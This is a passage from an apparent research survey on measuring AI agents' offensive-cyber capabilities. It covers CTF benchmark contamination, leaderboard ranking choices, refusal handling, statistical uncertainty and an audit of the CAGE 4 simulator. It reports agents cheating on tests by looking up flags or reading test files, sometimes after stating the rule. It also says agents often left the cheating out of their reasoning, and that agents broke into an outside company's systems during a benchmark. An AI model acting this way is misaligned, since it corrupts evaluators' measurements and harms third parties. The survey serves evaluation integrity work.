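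The researchers counted an agent as cheating if it searched for a published solution or tried to read the flag or other test materials from its own environment. They allowed general research into a technique. An AI judge read every trace, and a program searched for suspicious patterns. When the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The researchers excluded one set of 23 traces because the model, Grok 4.20, had barely acted.

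| Instructions | Attempts with cheating | Pass rate | Pass rate without cheating | Share of passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule against cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Standard rule | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Severe rule | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

With no rule, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, and 78 of those passes involved cheating. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that never cheated, and it passed none of its attempts.

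The standard rule told models to solve the challenge legitimately. The severe rule listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, but eight models still produced passes that involved cheating under it. Web searches for solutions fell sharply, but attempts to read test materials did not. In seven attempts, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it.

In a shorter article for Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the rules backfired on four models, but the full paper treats these increases as chance. Even when a model cheated in neither of two conditions, its result on a task changed 18.9% of the time, so two runs of the same model can differ on about four of the 23 tasks by chance. The researchers therefore advise against attributing a change of four or fewer tasks in one model's results to the instructions.

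The 26.1% figure probably understates what the models could do. A search for a solution counted as cheating even if it returned nothing, so some of the 78 passes may have been the agent's own work. With no rule, GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks, only two of them without cheating, which the paper describes as a fivefold inflation. Under the standard rule, it passed nine without cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight such passes to 20. The models' 34% to 36% pass rate under the two rules is therefore a better estimate of their ability, which suggests that cheating inflated the 41.5% pass rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points, not 15.

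On three cryptography tasks, though, models cheated in all 20 of their passes when there was no rule. Across all three conditions, models solved these tasks without cheating only once in 195 attempts.

### Why earlier audits found less

Earlier audits of Cybench had suggested that cheating was rare. CAISI found four successful lookups, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which Kouremetis and colleagues put at about 0.3% of its logs. They also cite the April 2026 Meerkat study, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful traces (3.4%).

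Meerkat's 3.4% is a share of all passes, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all attempts. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are a much larger share of each, at 37.1% of passes and 15.4% of attempts.

CAISI's figure covers only lookups that led to a solution, while Dreadnode counted the search itself. CAISI also tested older models, and its agents had to reach the internet through general programming tools rather than a dedicated search tool.

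Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' rules may have prevented some cheating. This can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI later acknowledged that its Cybench instructions had not forbidden models to look up flags or solutions. The published data don't show how much each of the other differences contributed.

Every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 on AISI's tasks, which have explicit rules. That is between Dreadnode's rates for the same model under the standard rule (30.4%) and the severe rule (8.7%). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. It also reviews traces by hand before publishing capability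 results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

### Where each flag came from

Milner and colleagues asked whether the trace showed how the agent obtained the flag, whereas Dreadnode had looked for broken rules. They ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF, with a limit of $3 per attempt. The agents recovered 1,056 flags.

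| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed, with no attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The researchers' strictest score counts only the first row, which lowers the models' scores by 17% to 23%. This seems too strict for puzzles such as simple ciphers, which a model can solve by reasoning alone. If those answers also count, the traces support 83.8% of the flags.

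The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. In one Cybench challenge, the flag was exposed, so all six models obtained it without an attack. That challenge was also one of the three on which nearly every pass in Dreadnode's study involved cheating.

Lookup was the main problem in Dreadnode's study but rare in this one, probably because Dreadnode gave its agents search tools and counted searches, whereas Milner and colleagues recorded where the flag first appeared. The 1.6% figure also misses contamination when a model remembers how to solve a challenge and then carries out the attack, because the trace looks like an ordinary solve.

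Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the traces separately. In an automated audit, their labels scored an average of 98.3 out of 100 for how well they matched the evidence, but this was one AI system checking another. Security researchers then reviewed 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 72 of the 77 verdicts that an attack had taken place (93.5%) and 13 of the 15 verdicts that none had (86.7%). Because the second group had only 15 cases, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

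### Live contests

A model can't have memorized the solution to a previously unpublished challenge, and an agent can't look it up. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) therefore tested agents in live human contests.

CTFusion places a program between the agents and the contest, so that all agents appear as one team but each sees only its own progress. The program forwards the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later submissions itself. Separate accounts would crowd the scoreboard with agents, and if the agents simply shared an account, the first to solve a challenge would mark it as solved for the rest.

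Lee and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses, with up to three attempts per challenge. The average success rate was 6.3% in five live contests in 2025 and 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges date from 2017 to 2023. They caution that this gap could reflect differences in difficulty as well as contamination. The ratings they used to compare the contests are only a rough guide to how hard each challenge was. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, though the comparison was small.

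Lee and colleagues also told agents not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information" about a challenge. The success rate on NYU CTF Bench across two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They attribute the drop mainly to contamination, but the instruction may also have discouraged models from using general knowledge that any competitor could use.

Their test of web search gives clearer evidence that agents look up answers. Adding a search tool to one harness raised its success rate on NYU CTF Bench from 12.6% to 24.1%, a gain of 62 solves across three models and 180 challenges. The researchers found 63 cases in which an agent had copied a flag from an outside source, enough to account for the whole gain.

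The main drawback of live contests is that results are hard to repeat. Lee and colleagues could not rerun each agent often enough to calculate confidence intervals before the contests closed. A model released in June can't enter a contest that ended in May, so its results may differ from those of earlier models because the challenges differ. The software also works only with contests on one hosting platform, which 45 of the 192 online contests listed from January to August 2025 were known to use.

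Evaluators can make the test repeatable again by hosting the challenges themselves after the event, as *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) did. But once competitors publish their solutions, models may look them up or train on them, as with any other challenge.

### Fresh vulnerabilities

Evaluators who need tests all year can use vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's knowledge cutoff, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench. Finding enough of them is difficult. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) covers 40 known vulnerabilities, but only three became public after any of the model cutoff dates the researchers could establish. With three tasks, a single success changes the score by 33 percentage points.

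*PentestEval* (2025) enlarges the newer group by adding 83 flaws that were never publicly disclosed to 208 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. *JavaVulBench* (2026), which tests whether models can detect vulnerable code, calls for users to report two scores, one for the full set and one for vulnerabilities published after the model's cutoff. A gap between the two scores suggests contamination only if the old and new tasks are about equally difficult.

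Each new model usually has a later training cutoff, so the supply of fresh tasks shrinks unless designers add more. *MobileCybench* (2026) warns that cutoff dates are not firm controls. A developer can update a model without changing its name, and an agent with internet access may find a security notice published after its training ended.

Designers can also make old vulnerabilities harder to exploit from memory. The kernel benchmark sets a new target for each run, so an exploit written for an earlier target won't work unchanged. ExploitGym uses fresh flags for a similar purpose. Neither measure stops a model from remembering the general method.

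*VEX-Bench* (2026) describes a direct test for memorized text, in which models had to complete excerpts from the public material used to build the benchmark. The only match came from a title already in the prompt. This is evidence against word-for-word memorization, but a model may remember how an attack works without being able to reproduce a document about it.

### Rewritten task families

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, rewrote existing challenges instead of finding new vulnerabilities. Their software changes how a program looks but not what it does, then runs the original solution to confirm that the challenge still works. They produced 24 versions, including the original, of each of 16 Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF, and tested nine models in 13 configurations.

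| Version of the challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names changed | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
| Names changed and irrelevant code added | 55.7% |
| Code disguised with a separate obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

Changing the names made almost no difference, so the models did not depend on recognising familiar names in the code. The drop in the lower rows is harder to interpret because the agent ran out of its 200,000-token budget in 97.9% of failures. A person would also need longer to read a program full of irrelevant code, so the drop does not measure how much the models had memorised.

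The results suggest that models rarely submitted flags from memory. The rewriting doesn't change what the program does, so a remembered flag should still have been correct in the disguised version. If most successes on the original challenges had come from remembered flags, the success rate would probably not have fallen to 28.4%.

This method multiplies the number of test runs. With five runs for each version and configuration, the full design requires 16 × 24 × 13 × 5 = 24,960. The software handles only Python, and the researchers chose challenges that models could already solve. Three of these remained easy in every version because the agent only had to run the program, so they did little to separate the models.

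### Repairing broken tasks

New or rewritten tasks still need working targets and reliable checks. When Lee and colleagues prepared NYU CTF Bench for their experiment, they found problems in 26 challenges, including missing files, inconsistent set-ups and incorrect categories. An agent could have failed some of these because the challenge itself was faulty.

A faulty check can raise scores. CAISI found that several models had passed tasks in its version of CVE-Bench by causing the required effect on the server without using the vulnerability being tested. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that success rates on CVE-Bench fell by 10% after the benchmark's maintainers closed a different loophole. Each repair makes new scores more accurate but harder to compare with old ones, so a published score needs the benchmark's version number.

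Breaking in through an unexpected flaw still shows capability, as Wang and colleagues argued for ExploitGym, but reading the answer from a file left in the test environment by mistake shows only that the test was insecure. CAISI found that a configuration file in its own set-up contained the solution to a Cybench task.

### Limiting internet access

Cutting off the internet is the simplest way to stop agents from looking up answers, but it removes resources that a real attacker would have. CAISI saw agents use the internet legitimately to install software, read documentation and consult a database of factored numbers for cryptography challenges. It now runs its coding tests offline but lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit approved sites.

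AISI previously left internet access on in some cyber ranges to make them more realistic. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that evaluators must now justify granting access. AISI is also adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, because it believes nearly impossible tasks encourage agents to exceed the limits of a test.

Containment is now a design requirement because agents taking a cyber benchmark in July 2026 broke into an outside company's systems, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed. In August, OpenAI announced controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and monitors that can trigger a review and interrupt risky activity. Such controls take time to build and can slow research.

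A test without internet access can still give misleading scores. Most of the unsupported flags that Milner and colleagues found were exposed in the test environment itself, so blocking the internet would not have removed them.

### Reading the traces

Trace review can catch lookups, exposed flags and broken tasks that other precautions miss. Asking the agent is not a reliable substitute, because models in AISI's tests described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning, so a reviewer has to examine the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

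A keyword search is not enough either. Milner and colleagues ran one on the command that first produced each flag, and it marked 28.2% of the flags from real attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and reveal an exposed flag in another.

AI judges can read the whole trace, but they make mistakes too. Dreadnode's judge tended to overlook cheating in traces of more than 100 messages, so Dreadnode added a second, automated check. CAISI got better results when it gave its judges the intended solution, examples of what to look for and clear rules. It also combined the verdicts of several judges and had people confirm the successful cases it reported.

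The time needed for human review rises quickly with the number of attempts. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' graders needed up to an hour per trace. At an hour each, Dreadnode's 1,518 traces would have taken one person 38 working weeks. Evaluators can save time by using AI judges to select traces for people to read, but any cheating the judges miss will remain in the score.

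## Ranking systems on a public leaderboard

Even when every pass is genuine, a leaderboard's ranking depends on how its organisers define an entry, how much effort they allow each one, how they treat refusals and how they combine results into a single score. Readers need to see these choices next to the ranking, because changing one can change which system comes first.

### A model or a model with its harness

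The security company Wiz ranks model-harness pairs on its *Cyber Model Arena* leaderboard. According to *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, the leaderboard launched with 257 challenges, and Wiz ran several models in several harnesses to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The current table has 57 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 ranks 31st in Claude Code and 54th in ADK React, a simple loop with a single command-line tool.

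| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | ADK React |
|---|---|---|
| API security | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| Cloud security | 56.5% | 46.4% |
| Web puzzles | 67.8% | 29.9% |
| Flaws in code | 36.3% | 14.3% |
| Overall | 59.3% | 42.0% |

The harness hardly mattered for API tasks, but the web score in ADK React was less than half the score in Claude Code. Timeouts may explain part of the gap, because Wiz stops every run after 1,000 seconds and Sonnet 5 took three times as long per solve in ADK React. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which leads the table, switching between ADK React and Google's own harness changed the overall score by only 0.2 points. Readers therefore can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points.

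The tools installed on the agent's computer also affect its score. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on all 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench. Switching from ordinary Ubuntu Linux to Kali Linux, a version for security testers, and adding more than 100 ready-made tools raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most challenges, 59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 52%. If entrants could bring their own environments, a difference in tools could outweigh the gap between those two models. Adding tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores in the well-equipped environment.

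Other boards, such as BB Arena, run every model in the same harness. BB Arena tests agents on 100 private web and API targets, which it calls labs. A shared harness makes the comparison between models cleaner, but it may suit some models better than others. Wiz's pairs are more useful to someone choosing a product.

For its Cyber Weapon Index, Booz Allen gave each model an attacker's computer and no harness beyond the ability to issue commands. Claude Mythos led with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13. Booz Allen then found that Claude Sonnet with an attack harness "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a 67-point gap. But Booz Allen gave no index score for Sonnet with the harness, so 67 points is the original gap between the models, not a measured gain.

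### What each attempt may use

Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026) describes the rules of its AI Range in unusual detail. Ten models each attempted ten web challenges ten times, for 1,000 runs in total. Every model had the same prompt and tools, and each run started with a fresh copy of the target. A run ended after 100 turns, and only a correct flag counted.

An organiser who gives each system ten attempts at a challenge can score the same result in two very different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one Hard challenge in one of its ten attempts, which counts as a tenth of a solve if the leaderboard averages over attempts, but as a full solve under pass@10. A score of zero may also partly reflect the turn limit, because Hack The Box found that agents often failed Hard challenges by running out of turns or going in circles.

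BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on November 25, 2026, gives agents a retry. Claude Opus 5 leads with 22 labs solved, ahead of Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. DeepSeek solved the most labs on the first attempt, 17, so it would lead if agents had only one try.

A limit on tokens and a limit on spending can favor different models. On BB Arena's labs, DeepSeek used 4.66 billion tokens at a cost of $33, while Opus 5 used 705 million at a cost of $923, so a tight spending limit would hurt Opus 5 more even though it used far fewer tokens. Organisers who want to know what an attacker can afford should cap spending, but also record tokens because prices change.

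Comparing scores obtained under different spending limits can also hide a gap. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% of Cybench attempts with a $2.10 limit, and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% with an $0.80 limit. When both had a $2.10 limit, DeepSeek led by 10 points.

Organisers also need a rule for runs that fail for reasons outside the agent. Wiz retries a run up to three times if its infrastructure fails, but doesn't retry a timeout. Kassianik and colleagues counted six connection and provider errors as failures for MiniMax M3, which lowered its score by at most 5 points. Wiz's rule gives a better estimate of what the model can do, while Kassianik and colleagues' rule suits a buyer, who would suffer the same outages.

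### Refusals and safeguards

An agent that refuses a task and an agent that tries and fails both score zero. But the refusing agent's score could jump if someone later bypasses the refusal or the developer lifts it for approved users. Kassianik and colleagues saw such a jump in the runs they made after OpenAI verified their account.

Correcting scores by leaving out refused attempts can mislead, as results for three versions of GPT-5.6, with 117 attempts each, show.

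| Model | Solved | Refused | Score with refusals as failures | Score without refused attempts | Later score, after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 11 | 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Terra | 77 | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Luna | 93 | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 72.6% |

If its refusals were excluded, Sol would have a perfect score based on 11 attempts. All three models did worse than this in the later runs, perhaps because they had refused many of the tasks they would have failed. A leaderboard can avoid this problem by publishing separate counts of solved, failed and refused attempts, along with the account type and the safeguards in force.

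BB Arena leaves a configuration (a model at one level of effort) out of the ranking if refusals stopped it in more than 10 of the 100 labs. This rule excludes 11 of the 31 configurations tested. Refusals are listed on a separate board. The rule could be unfair near the threshold, since a model could refuse ten labs and still be ranked on the other 90. This hardly matters in the current table, because the 20 ranked entries have one refusal in total.

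Booz Allen includes models that refuse to carry out attacks in its index and marks them with an asterisk. It reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused where it had no specially authorized account, though such models may still help find vulnerabilities. The index averages a score for finding vulnerabilities with a score for carrying out an attack. If a refusal counts as zero on the attack score, a model that scores 60 for finding vulnerabilities would get an index of 30, the same as a model that scores 30 on both. The asterisk is a warning not to treat the two as equally capable.

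Refusals also depend on how the tester words the task. When Booz Allen asked for stealth, OpenAI's general model refused, while a version specialized for security work carried out the same task. Counting refusals misses milder effects. Hack The Box noticed that safeguards sometimes made models hesitate or tone down their actions without refusing.

### How to combine the scores

Wiz's overall score is the plain average of four category scores, although the categories range in size from 23 challenges for cloud to 221 for flaws in code. Solving one more cloud challenge therefore raises the overall score by 1.09 points, compared with 0.11 for one more code challenge.

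| Rank | Code | API | Web | Cloud | Average of categories | Share of all 327 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15th | 41.8% | 78.4% | 85.1% | 62.3% | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| 19th | 58.5% | 77.8% | 55.2% | 66.7% | 64.5% | 62.0% |

The entry in 15th place ranks above the other because of its results on the 29 web puzzles. If every challenge counted equally, the other entry would lead by about nine points. Weighting categories equally keeps the largest one from dominating the score, but it also means that results on a small set of puzzles can determine the order. For a reader who cares mainly about one kind of work, the column for that category is more useful than the overall rank.

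BB Arena divides each lab into four rungs, from the first break to completing the attack chain, and counts a lab as solved only if the agent proves all four. A rung is proved only if the lab's own checking program registers the agent's action and the trace contains a proof unique to that copy of the lab. BB Arena breaks ties by the number of rungs proved.

This strict rule hides a lot of partial progress. Opus 5 proved 178 rungs, 88 in the 22 labs it solved and 90 in labs that earned it nothing in the main ranking. Qwen4 Max solved nine labs and ranks ninth, but it proved 132 rungs, the same number as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 12 labs and ranks fifth. Qwen4 Max starts attacks about as well as Kimi but finishes fewer.

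The Cyber Weapon Index uses a simple formula:

index = (vulnerability research score + attack score) / 2

The research score measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs. The attack score measures how far it gets through a seven-stage intrusion, with and without a stolen password to start from. In the original ranking, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both had an index of 38. Muse Spark scored 20 for research and 56 for attack, while Kimi scored 38 for both. Muse Spark took full control of the network in some runs, but Kimi never did.

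Neither weighting is wrong, but the choice affects the order. If the attack score counted twice as much as the research score, Muse Spark would score 44 and Kimi 38, and Kimi would fall from fifth to seventh, behind Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Organisers can test their own weights this way and report which positions depend on them.

The index also needs to define "achieved". The original report lists four models as having reached the final objective, but says only one could carry out the whole attack. Sanabria found this confusing and worked out from a second chart that full marks require a model to reach the objective reliably. Separate columns for "at least once" and "every time" would make the distinction clear.

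OpenSec, a leaderboard for AI agents that respond to security incidents, ranks models on separate measures rather than a combined score. By default, it favors models that gather evidence before acting and breaks ties by false-alarm rate. Readers can switch to a ranking by how well models contain attacks. All six models recognized the real threat when they acted, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 45% to 97.5%, so a ranking by detection alone would not have shown the main difference between them.

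Combining several benchmarks can help once individual tests saturate. Epoch AI merged about fifteen into one index and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. But most of those benchmarks measure the ability to build exploits, so a high score on the index is not evidence of skill at defense.

### How sure the order is

BB Arena's top three solved 22, 21 and 21 labs out of 100. If the labs are a sample of the many that its designers could have built, the 95% margin for a score of 22 is

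1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 100) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 points either way. Opus 5's result is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 30%, and the range for each of the other two is 13% to 29%. The ranking gives no good reason to think that Opus 5 is better than either.

Checking whether two ranges overlap is too crude for models further apart, because every model faces the same labs. Labs that are easy for both models or too hard for both widen each model's margin of error but don't show which model is better. A paired comparison uses only the labs that one model solved and the other didn't. If the models were equally good, each of these labs would be equally likely to favor either one. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

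Opus 5 solved 22 labs and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12. The table shows how strongly this difference would support ranking Opus 5 higher, depending on how many labs both systems solved.

| Labs solved by both | Only Opus 5 | Only Kimi | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 16 | 6 | 5.2% |

The gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with an overlap of 10 or 12 labs, but would just miss with an overlap of six. A method that treats the two sets of results as unrelated gives a margin of error of about 10.3 points on the 10-point gap, whatever the overlap. Pairing the results can't establish the order of the top two systems, because they differ by one lab, the smallest possible difference between unequal totals, regardless of their overlap.

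This test requires results for each task, not just totals. A Stanford research group publishes these results for 15 submissions to Shao and colleagues' NYU CTF Bench leaderboard.

Few neighboring ranks on a leaderboard may reflect a statistically significant difference. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared 13 models on the same 413 questions and applied McNemar's test to each of the 12 neighboring pairs. Only two pairs differed at the 5% level. The top two models scored 42.9% and 40.0%. The leader did better on 52 questions and worse on 39, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 17% of the time. The paper concludes that its leaderboard supports grouping models into tiers, not ranking them in a strict order.

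Testing many pairs also produces some apparent differences by chance. BB Arena's 20 ranked entries make 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, a 5% significance threshold would produce nine or ten apparent differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that ranking claims need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests. With 12 tests, the threshold becomes 0.4%, and only one of the two differences in *Legal Research Bench* would meet it.

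Organisers can express this uncertainty as a range of ranks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well models pick the right meaning of a word, resampled its test items many times, ranked the models each time and reported the positions each model occupied. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) derives ranges from paired tests instead. If two entries on a 20-entry leaderboard are clearly better than a given model and ten are clearly worse, the model ranks between 3rd and 10th.

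Running more attempts at each task doesn't make up for having too few tasks. Suppose a model always solves five of Hack The Box's ten challenges and never solves the other five. After 100 runs, its 50% score on those ten challenges is beyond doubt, but as an estimate of how it would do on similar challenges, 50% still has a margin of error of about 31 points either way. Executive Gov reports that a publication from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. CAISI shows that the two need different methods for estimating uncertainty, so a leaderboard should state which one its margins describe.

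### Cost, versions and missing systems

Cost per solve is the total bill divided by the number of solves. On BB Arena it is $41.97 for Opus 5, $19.01 for Grok 4.6 and $1.59 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus 5 cost about $890 more in total than DeepSeek and had one more solve, which may be due to chance.

The system with the lowest cost per solve isn't always the best value. Hy4 Flash has the lowest cost per solve on BB Arena, at $1.24, but it solved only nine labs. DeepSeek solved 12 more for another $22. Refusals can also distort the figure, because refusing costs almost nothing. Before verification, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve in Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench table, at $0.42, although it had refused 91% of its attempts. A board that ranks by value should set a minimum number of solves or show the solve count beside the cost.

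Boards also change their rules, and Wiz's has changed a great deal since launch.

| Rule | At launch | Current table |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 257 in five categories | 327 in four categories |
| Main score | Best of three attempts | Success rate for a single attempt |
| Time limit per challenge | None | 1,000 seconds |

The changes to the main score and the time limit both tend to lower results, so a model may score lower on the current table than at launch without having got worse. The version number beside a score therefore helps only if the old rules stay available. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* provides an example to follow from outside security. Arena, which ranks chat models by users' votes, has logged every change to its method in a public changelog since July 2025.

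Within a week of first releasing its index, Booz Allen added GPT-6 Astra in a second round of tests. Astra and Mythos were then the only models with full marks for the attack. Booz Allen reissued the report with the original text unchanged and an addendum that replaced the original rankings where noted. By October 28, the index had grown from 18 models to 30, and Claude Opus 5 was in first place. The earlier rankings remain available, so readers can see whether a model fell because its score changed or because stronger models were added.

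Organisers may want to retire saturated tasks, such as the easier challenges on Hack The Box's leaderboard, where most models had near-perfect results. Retiring them saves money but can make the differences between models look bigger. Suppose model A solves 70 of 100 tasks and model B solves 65, and both solve the same 40 easy ones. Without those 40, A scores 50% and B scores 42%, so the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 8. The evidence that A is better is no stronger, because the models still differ on the same tasks.

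A ranking can also mislead by leaving out important systems. The Next Web pointed out that the first Cyber Weapon Index did not include Astra, which OpenAI had placed at its Critical level a day earlier. BB Arena's ranked table omits Astra too. If a leaderboard listed the important systems it has not tested, or has tested but not ranked, and gave the reason for each, readers would not take first place to mean the best model in existence.

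### Ranking whole attack and defense systems

All the boards above except OpenSec rank attackers. In *Establishing Systems Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security* (2026), Adiga argued for boards that set autonomous attackers against autonomous defenders on realistic networks. She objects that CTF-style benchmarks test isolated puzzles and leave out the connections between machines, subnets and services. Each entry on her board is a complete system, so the ranking includes the effect of the harness rather than controlling for it.

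Adiga reports a first version of the framework and a leaderboard, with early results in which language-model defenders stopped language-model attackers. In *The Cyber Autonomy Arena*, Singer, Adiga and colleagues describe three parts that would make such a leaderboard practical: a common way to describe attackers and defenders, software that runs them on different networks without rewriting them, and a standard format for specifying new networks, which take a long time to build by hand.

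The number of matches grows quickly. Ten attackers, ten defenders and three networks, with five runs of each combination, would require 1,500 matches. The results also form a grid, which is hard to reduce to a single ranking. Suppose two defenders stop these shares of attacks:

| Defender | Against attacker X | Against attacker Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Q | 60% | 60% | 60% |

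The two are level, but adding another attacker like Y would put Q ahead, just as a new entrant can reorder a Bradley-Terry ranking.

An existing board for automated defenders avoids this by using only one attacker, but its ranking may not hold against others. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* found that the leaderboard for the CAGE 4 simulator and two later tables all rank defenders against the simulator's standard attacker. The leaderboard page doesn't mention this, although the organisers' paper did test the top four teams' best agents against stealthier and more aggressive attackers. Publishing the whole grid lets a company that mainly fears attackers like Y see that Q is the better choice.

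## Opening the method to outside challenge

Readers can't tell from published results alone, however complete, whether a test measured what its organisers think it did. To check, they need the tasks, the code and the traces. But once these are public, developers may train models on the answers, and attackers may copy working exploits.

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) introduced a partly open test in response to company and government assessments that "often lack transparency".

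### What a critic can do with each layer

Organisers don't have to publish everything or nothing. A benchmark has several layers, and they can open each one separately.

| Layer | What a critic can test | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Whether the scoring rewards a bad strategy | Entrants tune their systems to the rules |
| Scoring code | Whether the scores follow the rules | Entrants exploit a fault before anyone fixes it |
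| Harness | Whether other tools or settings would change the result | Attackers get a ready-made attack agent |
| Task texts and files | Whether the tasks work and need the claimed skill | Models train on them |
| Traces | How an agent obtained each flag | Models and attackers learn the solutions |
| Results for each task | Whether chance could explain a gap between two systems | Small, if the tasks stay private |

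A reader can work out from the rules alone how CyberArena would reward an agent for switching its service off. Other faults take two kinds of evidence to find. For example, the results for each task may show that every model solved a supposedly hard challenge, but only the traces can show that the flag was exposed.

### The CAGE 4 audit

CAGE Challenge 4 is a public simulator in which five software agents defend a company network against a scripted attacker. Defenders lose points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. All scores are therefore negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593.

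In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, published in November 2026, Rice, Park and Kwasinski of the Rochester Institute of Technology audited the CAGE 4 simulator and two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the only ones whose developers released both the code and the trained models. They first checked that they could reproduce the published scores.

| Defender | Published score | Auditors' score | 95% interval |
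|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

Both published scores held up. The problems lay in what the scores measure.

A defender's Restore action wipes a machine and rebuilds it from a clean copy, which takes five steps of simulated time. If the defender sends an agent another command before the agent has finished, the simulator discards the command without an error message. The team still loses a point for a discarded Restore, just as it does for one that runs. The reward tables in the simulator's documentation don't list this penalty, and the standard information given to agents doesn't show whether they are busy.

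KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid wasted commands because their developers added a check for busy agents. The auditors ran H-MARL Expert on the same 100 simulated episodes with and without the check. The simulator carried out exactly the same actions at every step, but the average score fell from −136.43 to −282.41 when the check was off.

The charge also explains most of the gap between the two defenders. With their checks on, KEEP sent 77.46 Restores per episode and H-MARL sent 37.20, so

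difference in charges = 77.46 − 37.20 ≈ 40.3 points

difference in scores = 187.32 − 136.43 ≈ 50.9 points

About 79% of H-MARL's lead therefore comes from incurring fewer Restore penalties. Penalizing Restores is reasonable, since a machine is out of use while it is being rebuilt. But a reader who relied on the documented reward tables would have attributed the whole lead to users' lost work and the attacker's damage.

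Chance affects the scores too. The official evaluation script can fix the random events in the simulated network, but not the defender's own random choices. Two runs of the same KEEP model on the same 100 scenarios differed by as much as 14.9 points. The auditors put the standard error of a 100-episode average at about 6.3 points. If other defenders vary as much, the 95% margin on the difference between two scores is

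1.96 × √(6.3² + 6.3²) ≈ 17 points

First and second place on the official leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. The organisers report a spread over 100 episodes for the best agent from each of the top four teams, without specifying what kind of spread it is. Outsiders can't check the results by rerunning the leading entries, because none of the four teams that finished above KEEP released its code or trained model. Later papers compare new defenders with KEEP and H-MARL because other researchers can run them, not because they scored best.

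### What the published tables left out

The auditors also examined the results published on the official leaderboard and in four papers from 2026. To compare two scores, a reader needs to know which version of the defender ran, how many runs there were and how much they varied, what the researchers counted, and which attacker they used. None of the five sources gives all of this.

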